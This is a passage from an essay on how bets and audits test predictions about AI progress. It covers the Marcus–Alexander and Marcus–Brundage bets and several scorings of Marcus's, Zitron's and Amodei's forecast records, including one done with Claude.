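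LeCun believes more broadly that AI needs to learn from video and physical experience. A correct answer in words doesn't show whether he is right, because describing what happens to the object is easier than guiding a robot arm to catch it.

### Alexander's argument about scale

Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged Marcus's general thesis in 2022. GPT-3 was about a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and made fewer mistakes, so Alexander saw no reason why an even larger model could not make fewer still. To show that the improvement must stop, Marcus would have had to name a kind of problem that no larger model could solve, and Alexander thought he had not.

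They disagreed mainly about what the mistakes revealed. Marcus took them as signs that language models lack a mental model of the world and that more data will not supply one. Alexander suspected that people build such models out of pattern-matching too, and that the ability comes gradually. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. He also cited the psychologist Alexander Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that a certain place always has snow. The man would not say what colour the bears there were, because he had never seen them.

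Neither example is strong evidence. One child is a very small sample, and similar scores can come from different kinds of mistakes. The man may have followed the logic but refused to vouch for something he had only heard from a stranger. Alexander was close to 50–50 on whether scale would be enough to produce a model of the world.

Marcus replied that he had called the failures evidence against the approach, not proof, according to *Open Thread 228* (Alexander, 2022). Alexander then changed his wording. Marcus also gave his own probabilities for two of Alexander's forecasts about how artificial general intelligence would arrive.

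| Forecast | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Without any further paradigm shift | 40% | 10% |
| Without adding something like symbol manipulation | 66% | 20% |

The two men were closer than they sounded, because Alexander also thought a paradigm shift was more likely than not. If general intelligence arrives without a paradigm shift, that favours Alexander's view by 40 to 10, or 4 to 1. If it arrives with one, that favours Marcus's view by only 90 to 60, or 1.5 to 1.

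However, Marcus and Alexander would first have to agree on what counts as a paradigm shift. Reasoning models such as o1 and models that check their proofs with Lean came after this exchange. Marcus can call a language model with a proof checker the hybrid he always wanted, while Alexander can call it ordinary progress.

### The bet on five pictures

A bet requires both sides to agree in advance on what would count as success. In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw the things named in a prompt but often mixed up how they were related. Alexander expected this to improve within months. A reader called Vitor thought solving the problem would take something close to general intelligence, and the two bet $100.

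*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) gives the terms of the bet. On 1 June 2025, the best image generator would get ten attempts at each of five prompts, such as an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any dispute.

Three months later, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed he had won. Google's Imagen did not generate images of people, so he had replaced the people in his prompts with robots, and he judged its pictures correct for three of the five prompts. He accepted a robot as a farmer partly because it wore a hat. Readers objected, and professional data labellers at Surge AI accepted the pictures for only one prompt, a robot looking at a cat in a top hat. Alexander withdrew his claim.

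| Date | Image generator | Prompts drawn correctly | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

Alexander was right about the direction of the technology but declared success too soon. He had judged his own bet, and he later agreed that the early models had got some details right by coincidence. Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) were also too eager. They gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, by the end of 2023, but none did.

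The terms were also generous to Alexander, as Vitor realized soon after agreeing to them. A generator that gets any one picture right only 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten attempts at a prompt (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). If the prompts are equally hard, it then has about a 77% chance of succeeding on at least three of the five, which would win the bet. This hardly mattered in the end, because ChatGPT 4o drew all five scenes correctly on its first try.

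Surge AI doubted that five fairly simple prompts could measure understanding well. Alexander then asked ChatGPT 4o for an image of a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key, and it still got details wrong. ChatGPT 4o's success in the bet is also weak evidence that making DALL-E 2 bigger would have been enough, because the two systems generate images in different ways.

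Marcus complained that Alexander had won a bet against an unknown reader but had not answered Marcus's own challenges, such as one from 2014 to build a program that could watch any television show and answer questions about it. But a bet against an unknown person tests a claim just as well as a bet against a famous person, if the unknown person made the claim.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus often proposes bets himself. In April 2024 he offered to bet a million dollars against Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise this to ten million. Musk never replied. In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) says in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*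 that Musk ignored a second offer too.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI after six years, agreed to a bet with Marcus. They announced it on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus had proposed most of the tasks earlier as tests of general intelligence, and the two left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Judges whom both sides accept will decide whether each task is feasible with roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A single system does not have to do all the tasks, but ten separate systems would not count.

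The judges have not ruled, so the last column of this table is only a rough assessment based on public results.

| Task | Human level | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and know when to laugh | Ordinary adult | Unsettled without a test on unseen films |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Ordinary adult | Probably feasible |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | Ordinary adult | Close, if the model checks its sources |
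| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adult | Unsettled |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Close, because software can look up each case |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Expert | Long enough programs, but doubtful reliability |
| Write Pulitzer-level books | The very best | No known example |
| Write Oscar-level screenplays | The very best | No known example |
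| Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries | The very best | Arguable, because of mathematics |
| Translate published proofs into a form a computer can check | The very best | Close |

The last task has changed the most. Marcus and Brundage narrowed it after the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to its original wording, which covered arbitrary proofs. An AI system now has to correctly translate all 20 of a set of papers from different areas of mathematics, each of which builds on results already in the formal libraries. Many of the results in OpenAI's October release came with Lean proofs, but Leech and colleagues note that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones. The length of the Riemann proof shows that size is no longer an obstacle. But a system would need to succeed about 97% of the time on each paper to have even a 50% chance of getting all 20 right.

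The scientific discovery could cause the biggest argument. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but Leech and colleagues consider at least three of OpenAI's October results worthy of a Fields Medal. They put the cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result, far below the bet's limit. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of these results but expects mathematicians who understand the new ideas to do a lot with them. The judges will have to decide whether a proof counts as a scientific discovery and whether settling an old question counts as "paradigm-shifting".

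Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the tasks. If AI cannot write a Pulitzer-level book or an Oscar-level screenplay, it has to do everything else on the list. Even if it had an independent 90% chance of doing each of the other eight tasks, Brundage would have only a 43% chance of winning. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. That was long before AI's mathematical breakthroughs in 2026, so the forecast is probably too favourable to him now, but he still looks more likely to win.

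The bet's odds are less informative than they look, because they mostly reflect how confident Brundage said he was. If he lost, Brundage would give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if Marcus lost, he would give $2,000 to one of Brundage's. To accept such odds for money, Brundage would have to be at least 91% confident (20,000/22,000 ≈ 0.91). But both men also promised to donate their amounts whatever happens, so the winner only chooses where the whole $22,000 goes. Someone who cared only about that choice would take either side if they thought each man equally likely to win.

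A win for Brundage would also be more informative than a loss. He and Marcus agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but seven would not be strong evidence against it. People have general intelligence, yet very few could write a Pulitzer-winning book.

In March 2025 Litt mocked predictions that AI would soon be better than people at everything, and the discussion led to a bet of his own on whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal. By August 2026 he had conceded, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. Because he had committed to a bet in advance, it was clear when he had been wrong.

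Without such a commitment, a critic can respond to each success by naming something else that AI has not done. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, calls this a "neverending shell game" and complains that people deny ever having doubted what AI has just achieved. A critic can still have a good reason to name a new test. Nobody has a complete list of what general intelligence requires, so people may not notice that an ability matters until they see a capable system that lacks it. It is evasive, though, to pretend that the earlier test never counted.

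### Whether to argue with Marcus at all

Under the LessWrong post about the table of states, the researcher Neel Nanda commented that engaging with Marcus was not worth it. Others disagreed. One argued that a debate is meant to persuade the audience, not the opponent, and another thought the post would be useful to send to people who trust Marcus.

The commenters also disagreed about how Marcus responds to criticism. One said that he usually admits a mistake if people point it out without attacking him, and that his readers would benefit most if he changed his mind. Another had tried three or four times and found his answers frustrating and in bad faith every time. Both accounts may be accurate, but a few anecdotes can't show which is typical. Marcus and Brundage did revise the mathematics task when Litt objected to it. The writer of the post became unsure whether publishing it had been a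 good idea and later smoothed things over with Marcus on X.

Alexander stopped after one exchange. He had answered Marcus partly because Marcus had tweeted about him 23 times in six days, and he took this as a sign to drop the subject. Repeatedly criticizing someone can also add to their prominence, as the rebuttals in *Fortune* probably did for Matt Shumer. Nobody seems to have measured whether rebuttals of Marcus persuade more people than they attract to his writing.

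Marcus objects that Newton and Alexander treated him as if he represented all AI scepticism. He names more than a dozen other critics of language models, including Emily Bender and Melanie Mitchell. Their arguments differ from his, so even a decisive test of one of his claims may have no bearing on theirs. People who want to test scepticism about AI tend to start with Marcus because he is the best-known sceptic, but his prominence is a poor reason to assume that his version of the argument is the strongest.

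## How a critic's whole record is scored

A test of one claim can't show how often a critic is right, because whoever picks the claim can pick a strong one or a weak one. Two people have tried to score larger parts of Marcus's record. Dave Goldblatt used AI models to score everything Marcus had posted in his newsletter, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reviewed seven predictions Marcus made for 2024. Their results depended heavily on choices they made before looking at any evidence, such as what to count as one claim and what cutoff date to use when judging it.

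### More than two thousand claims

*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (Goldblatt, March 2026) presents a dataset of 2,218 claims from the 474 posts that Marcus had written on Substack since May 2022. Anthropic's Claude scored each claim against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. In a more cautious cross-check, OpenAI's ChatGPT compared 164 themes in the posts with AI companies' own documents. Goldblatt concluded that Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked, and that he did best when he pointed to a specific technical fault.

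The results varied by topic. Claude judged 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations (made-up answers) to be supported, or about 68 claims, and 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble to be contradicted, or about 26. The remaining claims in each group did not necessarily get the opposite verdict, because Claude could also call a claim mixed. In a Hacker News discussion of the dataset, copied by the site frontpage, Goldblatt added that the evidence was strongest against the claims that deep learning was hitting a wall. Marcus had made more of these claims as the contradictions accumulated.

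In early 2025, Marcus conceded that he had not anticipated in his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research would work, but he called the essay "bang on" in most other respects.

One reader of the dataset took it to show that Marcus was becoming more accurate each year. Another replied, in effect, that Marcus had learned to criticize language models only where everyone already agreed. Yearly scores would rise under either explanation, so they can't show which is right. To find out, someone would also have to measure how many informed people disagreed with each claim when Marcus made it.

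### Models judging claims about models

Several readers objected that no human had checked the verdicts. Goldblatt replied that Claude and ChatGPT agreed on the clearest groups of claims, such as those about security flaws and the bubble, and he invited readers to report mistakes. One reader answered that this left strangers to do work Goldblatt should have done himself. The models' agreement is also weaker support than it seems, because they learned from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes, like Goldman's experts who don't judge independently. Goldblatt acknowledged that using a language model to judge claims about language models was circular and said he had no clean answer.

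Another reader looked for the evidence behind individual verdicts and found none in the dataset. Each entry gives only the date, the claim, its type, its target and a verdict. For example, Claude had marked as supported a claim that Tesla's "Autopilot" name misleads customers and may cause deaths. Goldblatt said real evidence existed for this, including federal crash investigations, but agreed that the dataset didn't show it. He described his work as closer to a structured first draft than a final verdict.

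He still thought the overall pattern was informative even if single verdicts were arguable. That is reasonable if Claude's mistakes are random. Suppose Claude misjudges one in five true claims and one in five false ones. A topic on which 80% of the claims are true would appear 68% true (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and a topic on which 20% are true would appear 32% true. The gap between the topics shrinks, but their order stays the same. If Claude is harsher on some topics than on others, the order may be wrong too, and only a human check could reveal that.

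The most damaging objection was to what the dataset counted. One reader listed "supported" claims that were vague, obvious or matters of opinion, including "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand." Others argued that even AI enthusiasts accept many of Marcus's individual claims, but that the conclusions he draws from them are much more doubtful. Claude scored every claim separately, so a true remark about hallucinations counted in Marcus's favour even if he used it to argue that the industry would collapse. A reader suggested linking the claims in each argument and giving less credit to true ones used to argue for a false conclusion.

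### Eight easy claims and two central ones

Suppose a critic makes ten claims about the coming year. Eight are easy, such as that chatbots will still make some mistakes, and all eight come true. The other two are the critic's main message, that AI will stop improving and that the leading companies will fail, and both turn out false. By a simple count, the critic is still right 80% of the time.

An auditor could instead give each claim a weight $w_i$ for its importance and a mark $s_i$ of 1 if it was true and 0 if it was false:

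$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum w_i s_i}{\sum w_i}.$$

The score is 8/28, or 29%, if each central claim counts as much as ten easy ones, and 8/16, or 50%, if each counts as much as four. An auditor who dislikes the critic can therefore lower the score by giving the central claims more weight, so auditors should set the weights before anyone knows which claims came true.

Using probabilities avoids some of this choice. Suppose the critic gave each easy claim a 95% chance and each central claim 80%, while an ordinary forecaster gave them 95% and 30%. The critic's Brier score is 0.13 and the forecaster's is 0.02, where lower is better. The easy claims don't affect the comparison, because both gave them the same chance. This method rewards people for knowing something that others did not, but an unimportant surprise still counts as much as an important one.

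Repetition also affects a count. Goldblatt's dataset has nearly five claims per post, and Marcus often returns to the same subjects. A claim repeated in fifty posts would be counted fifty times, whether it was right or wrong. The 63 claims about a bubble make up less than 3% of the dataset, so the total would hardly change even if all of them were wrong.

Weighting would not always count against Marcus. His prediction that hallucinations would persist looks easy now, but in 2022 people disagreed about whether larger models would eliminate them. The prediction was also one of his main points.

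### Seven predictions for 2024

Marcus summarized his seven main predictions for 2024 in a tweet that March. At the end of the year, he judged them all "pretty much right on the money" in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, with a possible caveat for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. He later asked Habryka for a critique.

Habryka used an inversion test, in which he wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which version fitted events better. For example, the opposite of "7–10 GPT-4 level models" is fewer than seven or more than ten. He then gave each prediction a score from 0 to 1.

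| Prediction | Marcus's view | Habryka's view | Habryka's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level | There were many | There were more than 20, from more than ten companies | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | GPT-5 never arrived | Reasoning models were a massive advance | 0 |
| Price wars | They happened | True enough, though the best models stayed expensive | 1 |
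| Very little moat (lasting advantage over rivals) | Still true | Leaning true, though the same companies stayed in front | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | Still true | Clearly true | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | More limited than most people expected | Among the fastest adoptions of any technology in American history | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | Modest at best, leaving out chip makers | Very large if Nvidia counts, and concentrated in few companies | 0.1 |

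Habryka's marks add up to 3.25 out of 7. He thought that 4 would also be defensible and that 5 would be a stretch.

Marcus called the review uncharitable. He said only about two models had been at GPT-4's level when he made the first prediction, and that people were surprised to hear there would be so many. He had explicitly offered GPT-5 as the standard, and it had not appeared. He also accused Habryka of inventing a definition of profits, and said that companies trying out AI was not the same as adopting it.

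Most of this dispute is about what the predictions meant. Marcus earns full marks on three more predictions if "7–10" means at least seven, a massive advance is measured against GPT-5, and chip makers' profits don't count. Habryka's total then rises from 3.25 to 5.8 without any new facts about 2024.

A predicted range with an upper limit should count as wrong when the actual number exceeds that limit, and a reader pointed out that Marcus would have been correct if he had written "7+". Marcus has a better case on profits, since he was writing about companies that make models. "Modest lasting corporate adoption" may be impossible to score. It could mean adoption that is both modest and lasting, or adoption that lasts only modestly, and nobody can tell at the end of a year whether adoption will last.

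The inversion test is good at exposing vague predictions, because a vague statement and its opposite can sound equally right. But the scorer also chooses what counts as the opposite. Habryka's opposite of modest adoption was adoption either close to zero or among the fastest in American history. Adoption that was fast but not record-breaking would fit neither version. The test also doesn't account for how hard a prediction was. "No robust solution to hallucinations" gets full marks, and would have even if everyone in the field had expected the same.

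Marcus's prediction about GPT-5 looks better when compared with other forecasts. A reader found old prediction markets in which people had given a 76% chance in January 2024 that GPT-5 would come out before 2025. By May, after Marcus's tweet, the odds were about even. If Marcus had given a 90% chance that it would not come out by then, his Brier score would have been 0.01, compared with 0.58 for January's crowd. He deserved some credit for this prediction, even though his broader statement about a massive advance looks wrong.

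The same prediction also depended on a brand name. If OpenAI had called one of its 2024 reasoning models GPT-5, the prediction's score would have changed even though the technology was the same. One reader suggested that Marcus should have predicted that nobody would release a system in 2024 that improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, mainly through larger-scale training. The reader thought this would have been fairly clearly correct but also uncontroversial.

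Marcus's claim to a perfect score covered only these seven predictions. In the same review, he admitted that he had been "flat out wrong" about investors. He had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round of funding, but it did, at a valuation above $150 billion. He also gave himself only partial credit for predicting that 2024 would be the year of disillusionment with AI. Including these two predictions would lower his score for the year.

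### Predictions that cannot fail

Some predictions are true whatever happens. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu audited another prominent sceptic, who writes mainly about the business of AI. A Reddit user had listed among Zitron's failures a prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked the original post and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI raised the money, so the prediction was literally correct, but Luu left it out of the score because any company that spends more than it earns must find money or close.

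The Reddit user counted this prediction as wrong, a literal reader would count it as right, and Luu counted it as neither. Luu's choice seems best, but it means the number of predictions in an audit depends on the auditor's judgment. Luu was harsh about Zitron's other predictions and checked the reasoning as well as the results. In November 2024, for instance, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its annual revenue grew from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025.

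### When the scoring stops

Goldblatt's cut-off date of 2 March 2026 had a large effect on how the claims about a bubble were scored, because there had been no crash by then. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, reports that between 6 October and 20 November Nvidia's shares fell by 47.5% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index by 17.9%. On 16 November Marcus (2026), in *Game over, man*, wrote that the bubble seemed to have finally popped, and noted that Oracle's shares had fallen about 61% since he declared "peak bubble" over its deal with OpenAI.

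If Claude scored the same claims again today, it would probably change many of its 26 "contradicted" verdicts. Whether it should depends on whether each claim gave a date. A prediction of a crash by the end of 2025 is still wrong. If a prediction gave no date, it could never be proved wrong, so it deserves little credit when a crash comes. Marcus (2026) recalls in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that he has been warning since August 2023 that generative AI might turn out to be a financial dud. Nvidia was worth roughly $1 trillion at the time of that first warning. Bomey's figures imply that it was still worth about $2.8 trillion after the fall, so an investor who sold its shares at the first warning would have missed a large gain.

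The cause of the crash matters too. Marcus had argued that Nvidia could not keep growing if its customers made no profit from its chips. Bomey lists fears about unsustainable AI spending among the causes, but also tighter credit, a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and votes against new data centres. Marcus (2026) wrote of the scandal that "None of this was on my bingo card." His warning deserves partial credit for its reasoning, which an audit could not assess if it recorded only whether prices fell.

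Moving the cut-off from the end of 2024 to the present helps Marcus on some predictions but makes his prediction of modest profits look worse, at least for Anthropic. He wrote in November 2026 that profits remained elusive for companies that make language models. A few weeks earlier, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) had reported from Anthropic's stock-market filing that the company had become profitable in record time, though with enormous commitments to pay for computing.

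### An optimist under the same rules

The same rules apply to Dario Amodei's March 2025 forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He made it at the Council on Foreign Relations and added that within a year "we may be in a world" where AI writes practically all code (Fortune, 2025). The 90% forecast is better than most of Marcus's predictions for 2024 in that it has a number and a deadline.

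The first part of the prediction fails the inversion test, because the opposite claim, that people were still writing more than 10% of the world's code in September 2025, fits events much better. The second part is harder to score because "may be" allows for any outcome. A strict auditor would have to drop it, just as Luu dropped Zitron's prediction about OpenAI.

Anthropic's figure for its own code in September 2026 does not show that Amodei's forecast was right, because he had spoken of code in general. The figure covers only one company, which makes the tool and has good reason to use it heavily. It appears in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American securities regulator on 2 November. A company can face legal penalties for false statements in such a filing, so the figure is more trustworthy than a remark in an interview.

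If Anthropic's own code counts, the forecast came true at most a year after its deadline, since a figure for September doesn't show when the share first passed 90%. No figure shows that it has come true yet for the world's code as a whole. Amodei was right that AI would soon write most of the code at companies like his, but wrong about the date. An audit that gives Marcus credit for a crash that came three years after his first warning should give Amodei similar credit for a forecast that came true a year late.

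The filing also shows that a share of code is an odd measure, because AI can reach 90% by adding a great deal of code, without replacing 90% of what programmers used to write. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a summary by a Chinese financial news site, each Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people still wrote 10% of that, each would be writing 4.5 times as much by hand as an engineer's entire output in 2024. If they wrote no more by hand than before, Claude's share would be about 98%. This comparison is rough, since the 90% and 45-fold figures cover different periods and may count code differently.

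Amodei also judges his own record leniently. In 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had advanced about as he expected over three years, give or take "a year or two", though he might not have predicted the specific direction of code. That margin is fair for a forecast of the next decade, but it is longer than the whole period covered by his forecast about code.

Enthusiasts can also overstate an optimist's record. Luu says admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy, but checking the same predictions gives 7%. That gap is much wider than the gap between Marcus's score of 7 out of 7 and Habryka's 3.25.

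### What a fair audit needs

Fixing the list of claims in advance is the simplest way to stop an auditor from choosing convenient ones. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed them every year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) is the seventh review. Brooks still grades himself, but readers can check his grades against the original predictions.

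For a critic who left no such list, the auditor could merge repeated claims and then draw a random sample from everything the person published. Someone who doesn't know how the claims turned out should decide what each one means, when it should be judged and how much it matters. The auditor should separately count claims that could never be proved wrong, so that readers can see how much of the person's output they make up.

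Each forecast also needs a probability. Marcus partly did this when he sorted his 25 predictions for 2025 into high, medium and low confidence. But he didn't put numbers on these levels, and 17 of the 25 are in the top group, including predictions that hallucinations and reasoning mistakes would continue. He should expect about one of the 17 to be wrong if high confidence means 95%, and three or four if it means 80%. Zitron, by contrast, said that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should be fired, and Gemini reached 750 million. Luu reasonably treats language like that as a claim to near certainty.

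Comparing a critic's predictions with another forecast shows whether the critic knew more than others did. A prediction market from the same week is ideal, as with GPT-5, but a simple continuation of the existing trend can serve if there was no market. Either one has to be based on what was known when the critic made the prediction. Readers of Habryka's review noted that seven to ten models sounded like a lot to the people Marcus talked to, but too few to people who had been following AI chip sales.

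AI models can do much of the sorting, but people need to check them. Luu had ChatGPT list Zitron's predictions, then read the posts and found that it had misread some, usually in a way that would have counted against Zitron. In *AI predictions 2025 report card*, Taylor-Watt asked three AI assistants to grade a set of forecasts and printed their marks beside the author's own, so readers can at least see where they disagree. For a dataset as large as Goldblatt's, two people could independently check 200 claims chosen at random. If they found that Claude was wrong on about 20% of them, its true error rate would probably be within six percentage points of that. They should not see Claude's verdict or the name of the person who made the claim, since reviewers in the experiment with Smith and Inoua judged the same paper very differently depending on the name.

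One reader of Habryka's review suggested that Marcus and someone with Habryka's outlook write predictions for mid-2026 together, after arguing about the wording. Adding an executive such as Amodei would test optimists and sceptics on the same questions, with the same deadlines and judges.
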